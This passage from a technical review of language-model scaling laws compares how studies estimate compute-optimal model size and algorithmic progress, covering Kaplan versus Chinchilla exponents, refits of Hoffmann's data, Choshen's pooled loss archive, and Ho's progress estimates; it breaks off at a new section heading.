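Here x and m are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, and K is the number of values that share one scaling factor. The constants γ, δ and ν are fitted, and this γ differs from Kumar's. The new term falls steadily as x or m increases, so the formula does not need a turning point in precision.

It does produce a turning point in the amount of data, because the rounding penalty grows as D^β while the ordinary data term shrinks as 1/D^β. Writing T·D^β for the penalty, the loss is lowest where the two terms are equal:

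D_crit = (B/T)^(1/(2β))

Training on more than D_crit tokens makes the model worse. Based on the fitted constants, D_crit for a model with 1 billion parameters is 1,730 trillion tokens with the common 16-bit format BF16, 27 trillion with an 8-bit format and 0.4 trillion with a 4-bit one.

The team trained 366 models, mostly with 41 to 679 million parameters and on 10 to 100 billion tokens. The law also predicted the losses of models with 1.2, 7 and 70 billion parameters, which were left out of the fit. But all three values of D_crit are larger than the biggest dataset in the main experiments, and the 8-bit value is 270 times as large as that dataset.

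### A general formula that can turn

The learning rate needs a formula that falls and then rises. The simplest adds two power terms:

L = E + b₁·η^−c + b₂·η^h

At low η the first term dominates, and at high η the second does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best learning rate:

η* = (c·b₁/(h·b₂))^(1/(c+h))

If b₁ and b₂ are powers of N and D, then so is η*. A rule like the Step Law therefore follows from a full formula for the loss, and one fit can give both the best setting and the increase in loss from using a different one.

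*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) builds a much more general formula from sums of this kind. Its inputs can include parameter count, dataset size, training steps, inference compute, and hyper-parameters such as the learning rate, the batch size and the spread of the initial weights. Each power term can change its exponent smoothly at one or more fitted break points. Further constants cap the loss, for instance at the level of random guessing, which a model may reach if its learning rate is far too high. A separate part of the formula describes overfitting on repeated data.

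The number of constants depends on how many inputs and breaks the researcher chooses. With m inputs, no breaks and one cap on the damage from badly chosen hyper-parameters, the full formula has 12m + 11 constants, or 47 for three inputs, compared with five in the two-input law. Simpler cases need fewer. If no text repeats, for example, the overfitting part drops out, which removes nearly half of the constants. Caballero's team choose the number of breaks by holding back some of the larger runs and checking which version of the formula predicts them best.

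On runs outside the range used for fitting, the formula had lower error than the simpler formulas on eight of nine language tasks and 14 of 23 image-classification tasks. Its typical error on Hoffmann's own runs was about 0.4%, against 1.7% for the two-input law. On the repeated-data runs of Muennighoff's team, it was 0.8%, against 6.2% for their effective-data formula. The full formula also usually beat variants that had parts removed but are just as flexible in principle, so its structure, and not only its flexibility, seems to help.

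The language tests varied N, the number of tokens processed and, in one case, the number of unique tokens, but not the learning rate. The team tested the learning rate on a small network for a simple classification task, varying it together with the spread of the starting weights and the number of steps. The formula's typical error on held-out runs was about 5%, compared with 8% for a version with the same number of constants but no extra terms for hyper-parameters. The team also found that the formula could extrapolate past a break only if some of the fitted runs came close enough to it. A sweep that ends below the scale where the best learning rate starts to bend may therefore miss the bend, even if the formula could represent it.

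## Why studies of the same law disagree

Untuned settings, the way researchers count parameters, and their choice of which runs to fit can all distort a fitted exponent. The best-studied case is the exponent a in N ∝ C^a, where N is the best model size for a compute budget C. Kaplan's team put it at 0.73 and Hoffmann's team at about 0.5. With a thousand times the compute, Kaplan's exponent implies using 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the tokens, while Hoffmann's implies about 32 times as much of each. For Chinchilla's training budget of about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, Kaplan's law gives a best size of roughly 820 billion parameters, compared with the 70 billion Chinchilla has.

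Kaplan's team also reported a higher exponent, 0.88, which they measured directly using the same batch size of about 500,000 tokens for every model. They then estimated how much compute each result would have taken with much smaller batches, which lowered the exponent to 0.73.

### Removing the differences one at a time

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's direct measurement and then corrected it in steps until they reached Hoffmann's result. In over 900 runs, they trained models of 5 to 901 million parameters on two datasets: OpenWebText2, which resembles Kaplan's data, and RefinedWeb, which resembles the web pages that made up about half of Hoffmann's. They estimated a from the best model size at each of several compute budgets. The shares in the table are percentages of the total fall in a.

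| Set-up | a, RefinedWeb | Share of gap | a, OpenWebText2 | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | | 0.864 | |
| Last layer counted | 0.706 | 38% | 0.699 | 48% |
| Warm-up shortened | 0.602 | 31% | 0.603 | 28% |
| Optimiser tuned | 0.497 | 31% | 0.518 | 25% |

The two datasets gave similar exponents at every step, so the difference in text between the original studies probably mattered little.

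Shares like these can depend on the order of the corrections, but here it makes little difference. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser without correcting the other two problems, a was 0.717 on RefinedWeb. Tuning therefore lowers the exponent by 0.118 when it comes first and by 0.105 when it comes last. The 0.717 is also close to Kaplan's adjusted 0.73, so his adjustment for batch size seems to have corrected the tuning problem but not the other two.

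### Counting the last layer

Looking up a token's vector in the embedding table takes almost no computation. The last layer uses a table of the same size to turn the network's internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which takes one multiplication per entry. Kaplan's team left out both the embeddings and the last layer when counting computation, perhaps because their models used the same table for both.

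Kaplan's method leaves out the compute used by the last layer, and this omission matters most for small models. The last layer holds 94% of the parameters that Porian and colleagues counted in their smallest model and 8% in their largest. Kaplan's method therefore understates the compute of the smallest model by a factor of 16 and that of the largest by 9%.

A counting error distorts the fitted exponent only if its relative size changes with model size. If every N were 15% too high, the coefficient A would absorb the error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested this on Hoffmann's models, whose published descriptions allow three readings of the parameter counts. The readings differ by up to 15.2%, but all of them give nearly the same constants and support about 20 tokens per parameter. Including attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens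 to one another, also hardly changed Porian's results, although it adds 10% to 21% to each model's compute.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, derived the effect of the count from published numbers. If models keep the same shape as they grow, the embeddings grow in proportion to the width and the other parameters in proportion to its cube. The total is then

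N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings and ω is about 47,500 for Hoffmann's models. They put N_total into Hoffmann's law, measured compute as Kaplan did, and solved for the best N. The solution is not a power law, so the exponent depends on where one measures it. With the constants from the 2024 refit, their formula gives an exponent of 0.85 at 10 million parameters, 0.61 at 100 million and 0.54 at 1 billion. For very large models it settles at 0.51.

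Pearce and Song then simulated Kaplan's study, using Hoffmann's law to generate losses for models ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. A single line through the best sizes had a slope of 0.78 with the refitted constants and 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and got a slope of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters.

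Pearce and Song attribute the whole gap to counting, whereas Porian's team attribute less than half of it to counting. The two papers start from different figures, as Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, which Kaplan had already adjusted for batch size. Their simulation also leaves out warm-up, which Porian's experiments show to be important. Finally, it includes far smaller models than Porian's, and embeddings matter most in small models, so the share due to counting depends on the range of model sizes.

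The choice of formula caused a second disagreement. Kaplan reported that the lowest loss for a given compute budget C falls as C^−0.057, while the refit of Hoffmann's law implies C^−0.178. Kaplan's exponent applies to the whole loss, while Hoffmann's applies only to L − E, the part that scale can remove. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's formula to losses simulated from Hoffmann's law, they got an exponent of −0.069, much closer to Kaplan's. Averaging exponents from the two formulas would therefore be misleading. Studies also still differ in how they count parameters. Pearce and Song list seven later studies that exclude embeddings and three that include them.

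### Warm-up and tuning

Kaplan's schedule raised the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, any model with fewer than 79 million parameters would finish training before this warm-up ended. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to complete the warm-up, which made the best number of tokens too high at small compute budgets. Because it started too high, the best number of tokens grew slowly with compute, and the best model size appeared to grow quickly. Porian and colleagues instead warmed up each model for as many tokens as it had parameters.

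The fixed batch size also hurt small models. With 500,000 tokens in every batch, a small model reaches its compute-optimal point in only a few hundred steps. The team swept the batch size and learning rate on models of up to 108 million parameters, then fitted rules to the results to set both for the other models. They also had to tune β₂, which controls how long Adam averages the squared gradients, because the usual value of 0.95 worked badly with small batches. The final batch sizes ranged from about 41,000 tokens for the smallest model to 1.3 million for the largest.

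With Kaplan's method, the best ratio on RefinedWeb fell from about 1,500 tokens per parameter at the smallest compute budget to 8 at the largest. After all three corrections, it stayed between 14 and 16. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the corrected law predicted a best model size within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

Hoffmann's team had suspected a different cause, Kaplan's learning-rate schedule. The rate reached zero only after 131 billion tokens, so a run that stopped at 10 billion had hardly lowered it. Matching the decay to the length of each run reduced the exponent a only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the final result of 0.497 came from runs with no decay. Pearce and Song's tiny models gave 0.49 both without decay and with Hoffmann's schedule. Decay has little effect on the best split between parameters and tokens, but it does lower the loss, and by more at larger budgets, so researchers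 who pool losses need to record it.

Porian's team tuned the settings only for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favoured the answer they were looking for. They think this unlikely, because the original settings already favoured longer runs of small models and the tuned settings worked on a second dataset. All three problems shrink as models grow, so a researcher with a large budget might never notice them, but they distort forecasts extrapolated from small runs.

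### When agreement or data quality misleads

Studies that share a flaw can also agree. Henighan and colleagues (2020) modelled images, video and other data and found exponents close to Kaplan's 0.73, which looked like evidence for a general law. But Porian and colleagues point out that this work, like Kaplan's, omitted the last layer and used a long warm-up. Pooling the two studies would have made the wrong exponent look more certain.

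DeepSeek LLM reported different exponents for different datasets, which Czech and colleagues list as 0.450 for an early in-house dataset, 0.524 for a later one and 0.578 for OpenWebText2. The paper attributed the differences to data quality, with better text favouring larger models. However, Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on OpenWebText2. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated the text, because the dataset contains only about 30 billion tokens. If so, repetition caused part of the apparent effect of quality.

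### Refitting Hoffmann's own data

The three methods in Hoffmann's study also gave inconsistent values of a. Two put it at 0.50 and 0.49, but the constants of the two-input law implied 0.454. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted that law, correcting for rounding and for the optimiser's early stop, and got 0.513, which removed the conflict. Training and counting could not have caused the conflict, because the refit used the same runs.

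The early stop also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann's team estimated uncertainty by refitting the law to resampled runs, but each refit stopped close to where it had started, so they reported a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for a. Besiroglu's 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, and Besiroglu's team estimates that a range as narrow as Hoffmann's would take about 600,000 runs. Anyone who weights published exponents by their stated precision would give almost all the weight to Hoffmann's.

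Even after the refit, some constants are poorly known. For example, the estimate of B is 2,085, with a standard error of 1,293. At 10^26 operations, the refitted law is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The fit also depends on five runs that Besiroglu's team excluded, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. Including them raises β from 0.366 to 0.452 and makes B six times as large. The paper reports *a* as 0.512 both with and without these runs, but the constants fitted with them imply 0.57.

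The two-input formula doesn't seem to cause much of the disagreement. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the same runs with a small neural network and with kernel regression, which predicts each loss from nearby runs. Both methods predicted losses more accurately than the formula, but the network's compute-optimal curves agreed fairly well with a = 0.513.

### Gemstones: one set of models, many slopes

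In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models to measure how much such choices matter. The models have 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers, and widths of 256 to 3,072 units. The team trained each one on 350 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and released more than 4,000 checkpoints. These include some from shorter runs at half the learning rate and some from runs that ended with a cooldown, in which the team lowered the learning rate to zero.

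They estimated a in two ways. The envelope method plots the loss of every checkpoint against compute, keeps the checkpoints on the lower edge, and fits a line to their model sizes. McLeish's team define this edge as a convex hull, the tightest curve without dents that passes below all the points. The second method fits the two-input law to all the checkpoints and calculates a = β/(α + β).

| Checkpoints used | a, envelope | a, two-input law |
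|---|---|---|
| All from the main runs | 0.458 | 0.697 |
| Up to 100 billion tokens | 0.499 | 0.699 |
| After 120 billion tokens | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.513 | 0.674 |
| After a cooldown | 0.597 | 0.699 |

Keeping only the checkpoints after 120 billion tokens raises the envelope's slope from 0.458 to 0.799, probably because all the remaining checkpoints are past their compute-optimal points. Even at 50 tokens per parameter, a model with 2 billion parameters reaches that point at 100 billion tokens. The best model for a given budget is therefore usually the largest one that the budget can train for 120 billion tokens. Its size is C/(6 × 120 billion), which is proportional to the compute C, so the cut pushes the slope towards 1. With embeddings left out of the parameter count, the slope is 0.967.

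The lower learning rate seems to raise the envelope's slope by 0.055, but the runs that used it lasted only 100 billion tokens. Compared with main-run checkpoints from the same range, the increase is 0.014. A cooldown has a larger effect, about 0.10 on the same comparison, but the team ran the cooldown models before changing the widest models' settings to stop sudden jumps in the loss.

The two-input law gives steadier estimates, between 0.67 and 0.75, but they could still be wrong. On all the main checkpoints, its estimate differs from the envelope method's by 0.24, more than the original gap between 0.73 and 0.50. When McLeish and colleagues left out one model at a time, however, the envelope method gave the more stable recommendations.

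The most useful result for pooling in the Gemstones paper is a comparison of five of Hoffmann's models with the five Gemstones models closest to them in size and shape, trained on nearly the same number of tokens. Fitting the two-input law to all the runs in each study gives an exponent of 0.513 for Hoffmann's models and 0.697 for the Gemstones. Fitting it to only the matched runs gives 0.612 and 0.632. Matching removes most of the difference between the studies, although with only five models on each side, some of the agreement may be luck.

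Exponents are this fragile because the loss is nearly flat around the best split between parameters and tokens. Under the 2024 refit, doubling Chinchilla's parameters and halving its tokens would raise the predicted loss by only 0.004. A systematic error of a few thousandths in the loss can therefore move the apparent optimum a long way. For the same reason, a law can have a doubtful exponent and still predict losses well. A two-input law fitted to the Gemstones models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters predicted the late-training losses of the larger models with an average error of 0.63%. This favours pooling losses across studies over pooling the constants each study reports.

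### What papers leave out

Readers can correct a study's results only if they know how the results were obtained. Of the 51 papers surveyed by Li and colleagues, 23 did not describe how they optimised the fit, and only 19 shared analysis code (the survey's text gives 19 of 42, its summary table 19 of 51). Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, and 17 provided scores or checkpoints that others could use to redo the fit. Most papers that reported the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50, and only 13 papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters.

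Li's team also refitted Hoffmann's runs, Porian's runs and a set of their own, which covers models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. They changed one decision at a time, and every decision they tested had some effect on the fitted law.

The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters often depended on the range of ratios in the runs used for fitting. When the team kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the law's optimum was below 18 for budgets above 10^22 operations, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. The fit also depended on where the search for the law's constants began. On Hoffmann's data, a search that began at his published constants ended almost where it started, although a search from the full grid of starting points found a better fit. Kaplan's formula fared worst, since it consistently put the best number of training tokens at one.

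Approximating compute as 6ND made no visible difference to the law. Neither did leaving embeddings out of the compute but not out of N, but leaving them out of N changed the law substantially for Porian's runs. Using one learning rate for every model size also changed the law, but including the runs at all learning rates gave nearly the same law as keeping only the best run for each size. That last result is mildly encouraging for pooling runs of uneven quality, though it comes from a single set of models.

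The survey ends with a checklist for authors, in four parts:

- The law: its formula and variables, the constants to fit, the principles behind the formula, and any assumptions about how the variables are related.
- Training: the number and sizes of the models, the data and any repetition, the rules for counting N, D and C, and the hyper-parameters, including whether they change with scale.
- Data collection: which checkpoints enter the fit, which test text and metric the authors use, and whether they interpolate or otherwise alter the scores.
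- Fitting: the objective, the algorithm with its settings and starting points, any runs left out, and how the authors check the result.

Answers to these questions would have exposed most of the problems described above. The training questions cover Kaplan's count, warm-up and batch size, and the question about checkpoints covers the choice that changed the Gemstones slope most. But disclosure doesn't prevent such errors. Kaplan's team had reported their 3,000-step warm-up, yet Porian's team showed how it had affected the exponent only four years later. The checklist also doesn't ask for unrounded constants. Besiroglu and colleagues found Hoffmann's more precise values only in comments that his team had left in the paper's source file.

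## Pooling training losses from many model families

Scaling laws fitted by different groups often agree on losses but disagree on constants, so it is better to collect losses. Choshen and colleagues built an archive of losses from 485 pre-trained models in more than 40 families, with measurements from 1.9 million training steps. They fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to these losses and checked whether constants from one family could help predict another. This is the most direct test so far of the proposal to pool runs.

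### The archive and the ordinary fit

The team focused on families whose largest model has more than 3 billion parameters and whose developers had published their losses or agreed to share them. When a paper showed losses only in a figure, they read the values off the plot. The archive ranges from GPT-3 and Gopher to fully open projects such as Pythia and OLMo, and includes some designs other than the ordinary transformer, such as Mamba.

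For each family with at least three models, the team followed the same steps:

1. Set aside the largest model as the target.
2. Fit the two-input law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the losses of the smaller models by minimising the squared error.
3. Use the law to predict the target's loss at several late checkpoints.
4. Average the errors, each as a percentage of the measured loss.

They repeated this while varying the number of models, their sizes and the portions of the training runs they used, and so got over 1,000 laws from 40 families.

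Fitting to checkpoints from throughout training gave much better predictions than fitting only to the end of each run, but including the earliest checkpoints could make them worse. For some families, including OPT and Pythia, the error was above 15% with all checkpoints and 4% to 10% without those from the first 10 billion tokens. Assuming that the target model would do no better than the smaller models gave an average error of 18%.

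A single odd model could spoil a fit. For example, adding Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model made predictions for the largest Pythia model worse. The team tried to find such models in advance by predicting each one from the others and looking for the largest error. But in 58% of cases, removing the model with the largest error hurt the final prediction more than removing any other model. They recommend training at least five models, which can be small, so that no single one affects the fit too much.

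### Borrowing constants from another family

A developer who has trained only one model of a new family can't fit the whole law, because the parameter term has the same value at every checkpoint. For a model with N₁ parameters, the loss curve is

L(N₁, D) = c + B/D^β, with c = E + A/N₁^α

The checkpoints determine c, B and β, but they can't show how much of c is irreducible and how much would disappear in a larger model. Choshen's team therefore took A and α from the law published by Muennighoff's team and fitted only E, B and β to the new model. The prediction for a larger model, with N₂ parameters, is then

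L(N₂, D) = c − (A/N₁^α − A/N₂^α) + B/D^β

The borrowed constants affect only the bracket, which is the expected drop in loss from the extra parameters. With the constants from the 2024 refit of Hoffmann's law, A = 482 and α = 0.348, the parameter term is 0.356 at 1 billion parameters and 0.181 at 7 billion, a drop of 0.175. If the 1-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of text should reach 2.325.

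In the OLMo family, this method used checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model to predict the loss of the 7-billion-parameter model with an error below 1%. In the example above, ignoring the difference in size would have caused an error of about 7.5%, so the borrowed constants can account for most of the gap between two such models.

The method did much worse on OPT, a family of models from Meta. Predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when the team started from an 8.7-billion-parameter model, by 25% from a 13-billion-parameter one and by 15% from a 30-billion-parameter one. The borrowed constants may be partly at fault, since the error shrinks as the two models get closer in size. But even a badly wrong estimate of the gain from added parameters would explain only a small part of the 37% error, because with the constants used above, going from 8.7 to 175 billion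 parameters lowers the loss by only 0.11, about 5% of a loss of 2. The rest probably came from the constants fitted to the OPT model's own curve, or from the way its losses were recorded.

The borrowed constants suited most of the other families. The exception was T5-Pile, an encoder-decoder model, in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. T5 models also learn to fill in missing stretches of text instead of predicting the next token. Since both the architecture and the training objective differ from those of the other families, this one failure isn't enough to tell which difference matters.

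The successes are weaker evidence for shared constants than they seem. Muennighoff's constants explain only 71% of the variation in his team's own single-pass losses, yet they worked well for OLMo. When the parameter term is a small part of the loss, a poor value of α can still give a good prediction. The test therefore supports borrowing constants for a modest increase in size, but doesn't show that different families have the same exponent.

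### How accurate a prediction needs to be

To judge these errors, Choshen's team surveyed experiments comparing two similar models that differed in one way. They found no widely adopted change that researchers had justified with a difference in loss of less than 4%. They also noted that models trained in the same way with different random seeds can differ by up to 3.5%. (The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the training text, or both.) The team concluded that an error of about 4% is the best anyone should expect or require of a scaling law, and that even a 20% error can be small enough to distinguish between many design choices.

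| Change | Difference in loss |
|---|---|
| Twice as many training tokens, 400-million-parameter models | about 4% |
| Removing duplicates from Pythia's data | about 5% |
| Different mixtures of data | up to 6% |
| A different kind of data | about 10% |
| Correcting inconsistencies in the code for Pythia 6.9B | 40% |
| 30 times as many training tokens, 400-million-parameter models | 50% |

A 4% error is more serious for large models. The refit of Hoffmann's law predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, and more parameters and tokens could remove only 0.156 of it. A 4% error is 0.079, half of that removable part. The removable part falls as C^−0.178 when developers split their compute well between parameters and tokens, so halving it takes about 50 times the compute. Even a 1% error corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. A prediction within 4% can therefore still be useless for choosing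 between two good recipes.

Seeds can also matter much less than the 3.5% figure suggests. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across seeds, which is 0.27% of a loss of 3. The standard deviation was nearly as large when only the starting weights or only the order of the text changed.

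Larger deviations do occur. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more versions of a Pythia model with new seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs were clear outliers, so the 3.5% figure is better read as a limit for unusual runs than as typical noise. A pooled fit that gives outliers less weight could aim for much better accuracy than 4%, at least for small models. Choshen's team suspect that large models vary more, and few groups can afford to train those twice.

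### Why the families could not be merged

Choshen's team had hoped to give general advice on which small models to train before a large one. They charted how the prediction error for individual families depended on the number of models, their size and the share of training completed. They could not combine these charts into an informative one for all families, because the families cover different sizes and ranges. For example, OLMo supplies models of 1 and 7 billion parameters, while OPT extends to 175 billion. A combination such as four models, the largest a tenth of the target's size, exists in only some families.

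All five constants in the laws also varied widely between families, although part of this variation arises because A tends to rise with α, and B with β, in the fits. A single law for the whole archive would have to explain the differences by features of the recipe. Many of these are discrete, such as the choice between a transformer and Mamba, so a law can't interpolate between them as it can between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The team borrowed constants across families but never fitted one law to all 485 models.

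### Ten years of published perplexities

Ho and colleagues fitted one scaling law to models from many groups, using publication date as a proxy for the training recipe. They wanted to know how much of the progress in language modelling between 2012 and 2023 came from larger models and datasets and how much from better algorithms. Their data are perplexities on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank.

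Their formula assumes that progress multiplies the effective numbers of parameters and tokens by a constant factor each year. If Y is the year of publication and Y₀ a reference year,

N_eff = N·e^(g_N·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(g_D·(Y − Y₀))

In the preferred version, which has no irreducible loss, the law is

L = A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years.

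The team compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. In the March 2024 preprint, the preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. In the final paper, published later that year, it gave 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Combining estimates from the different versions gave 7.5 months, with a much wider 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. Across that interval, a year of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of between 1.4 and about 130.

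The paper's best-known figure is an extrapolation. At one doubling every 7.5 months, algorithmic progress would have doubled 14.4 times from 2014 to 2023, improving performance as much as a roughly 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold. Ho's team warn that they did not observe a compute saving of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data. They also used Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing out a joint result, to divide the improvement in predicted performance between scale and algorithms. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement, and algorithms for 5% to 40%.

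The team tested one feature of the recipe directly by adding a constant for the 103 transformers among their models. A transformer's loss was 5.4% lower than that of another architecture with the same N, D and date. At the largest recent budgets, that reduction was equivalent to using 9.6 times the compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. These two figures imply that loss falls very slowly with compute, roughly as C^−0.025, so a systematic error of 1% in the losses would change the estimated compute multiplier by about half. The models in the dataset differ in tokenizer, text preparation and test procedure, any of which could cause an error of that size.

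This formula has no separate term for data quality. Ho's team acknowledge that they can't distinguish better text from better use of the same text, since either one raises D_eff. The preferred fit attributed nearly all the progress to D_eff and almost none to N_eff. Anson Ho later wrote, in a footnote to the Epoch AI article on software progress, that small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse this split, while the total stayed fairly stable. The split therefore may not mean that data were the main cause.

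### Revisions of the estimate

The most serious challenge to the method is selection bias. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that some laboratories have better algorithms than others in the same year, and that a laboratory may take this into account when deciding how much data to use. If the better laboratories use more data, the fit attributes part of their advantage to D, so it overestimates β and underestimates progress. If they use less data because their algorithms need less, the fit underestimates β and overestimates progress.

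Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from Ho's study. With true progress set at 45% a year, the method's estimate was 16.5% when algorithm quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact values depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

Whitfill compared Ho's β, about 0.04, with the value of about 0.37 from controlled experiments to judge which error had occurred. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by β, so a β nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting this would lengthen the halving time from 7.5 months to more than five years. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass, and there is good reason to doubt it. Ho's preferred law omits the irreducible loss, E, so its β describes how fast the whole loss falls, whereas the experimental β describes only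 the removable part. Leaving out E lowers the fitted effect of the date as well as β, so the ratio between them may hardly change. Ho's team report that including E made no practical difference to their halving times. Selection bias remains possible, but the ninefold figure probably overstates it.

In February 2026, Epoch AI published Ho's own review of the evidence. It gives the 2024 estimate as a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 based on updated data. Whitfill had found an error in the code, but correcting it changed little. Ho's personal guess is higher, at 10 times a year with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, partly because it covers all of training, not just pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a successor study that pooled benchmark scores instead of perplexities, has a main estimate of 6 times a year.

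Experiments have given lower rates. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold reduction in training compute. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute used in 2023 raised this to 3,360-fold, with a factor of 352 from the move from LSTMs to early transformers, 3.7 from better advice on splitting compute between model size and data, and about 2.6 from everything else. This is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 a year over the eleven years from 2012. They report that Ho's estimate of 22,000-fold is 6.5 times larger, but that estimate covers only nine years. At the yearly rate of 2.83 they quote for Ho, eleven years would give about 93,000-fold, so the gap is closer to a factor of 28.

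Their results also cast doubt on using dates to measure progress. The compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so an invention whose benefit increases with compute will look like steady progress over time, even if nobody invents anything else. The measured rate then depends on the baseline. Gundlach's team considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute. The series appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no improvement relative to ordinary transformers, over which it has a constant twofold advantage. More than half of the models in Ho's fit (127 of 230) were not transformers, so the rate for that period is a poor guide to what current developers can expect.

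| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly reduction in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Published perplexities | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, preferred version | Published perplexities | 3.9-fold | 2.1 to 12 (90%) |
| Ho and colleagues, versions combined | Published perplexities | 3.0-fold | 1.4 to 130 (95%) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Updated perplexities | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
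| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | none given |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small experiments, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The lowest figure, from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, may be low because some improvements help only in large models or with long inputs. The team also used one tokenizer throughout, so the figure excludes any progress in tokenizers. The result is sensitive to which recipes and datasets are chosen to represent each year, and the narrow interval doesn't account for that choice.

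*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses an older version of Ho's estimate, the preprint's 8.4 months, as one of its inputs. The paper supports this figure with the falling price of running openly available models, which algorithms alone reduce 3.2-fold per year at a fixed benchmark score. But developers can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training, so a similar rate for prices only weakly confirms the estimate.

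### What the collections record

Neither collection was designed to estimate the effects of data quality, training objective or hyper-parameters. The table compares both collections with the logs that Zhang and colleagues used to train a neural network to predict losses.

| | Choshen's archive | Ho's fit | Zhang's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 485 models, over 40 families | About 231 models | 5,130 runs, two projects |
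| Result | Loss during training, some benchmarks | Test perplexity | Loss during training |
| Data | Token count, number of passes, link to the source | Token count | Token count, name of the project |
| Objective | Implied by the architecture type | No field | No field |
| Hyper-parameters | No field for optimiser settings | No field | Optimiser, learning rate, schedule, batch size, weight decay and others |
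| Other | Seed, compute | Publication date, transformer or not | Depth, width, number of attention heads |

None of the three contains a measure of data quality. Choshen's archive comes closest, because its links would let someone obtain the text and score it. Ho's team checked in appendices whether tokenizers, repeated passes over the data and input length changed their results, and found that they mostly did not. The main formula has no separate terms for these factors, so any effect they have is counted as part of the effect of the date.

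The missing hyper-parameters matter for accuracy. On held-out runs, Zhang's predictor had an average error more than 40% lower than the two-input law's for one project and more than 20% lower for the other. It also captured an interaction between the choice of optimiser and the best weight decay. But it can't predict which settings make training fail, because the team had removed runs that were unstable or failed to converge. Ajroldi and colleagues have since released all their runs, which cover five learning rates and seven batch sizes. Adding these runs to a pool would improve its estimates of the effects of those two settings, but not of data, because every run used the same dataset.

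A pool with more datasets might make it possible to predict results on a new dataset. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to predict benchmark accuracy, leaving every run on the C4 dataset out of the training data. The network predicted accuracy better than fitted curves did on unseen datasets and architectures, even though two of the competing methods were given the true future losses. No comparable test exists for the training objective. For such a test, the archive would need several model families that share their data and architecture but differ in objective, and T5-Pile differs from its neighbours in both objective and architecture.

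## Pooling benchmark scores from released models

Most developers never publish their training losses, and published losses depend on the tokenizer and the test text. Benchmark scores are easier to pool because anyone can test an open model on a fixed set of questions, and the share of correct answers has the same unit whatever the tokenizer. Even closed models such as GPT-4, whose size and training data OpenAI has not disclosed, have public scores. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard tested thousands of models in the same way. It closed in March 2025, but *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026.

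Unlike a loss, a score has a floor at the level of guessing and a ceiling at 100%. Researchers therefore usually fit an S-shaped curve:

score = g + (1 − g)·σ(x), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here g is the score from guessing, and x is the model's ability at the task, which tends to rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. On a test with four options per question, g is 0.25, and raising x by 1 adds about 2 percentage points to the score if x starts at −4, but 17 points if it starts at 0. Scores near the floor or the ceiling are therefore weak evidence about which recipe is better.

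### Predicting scores from design choices

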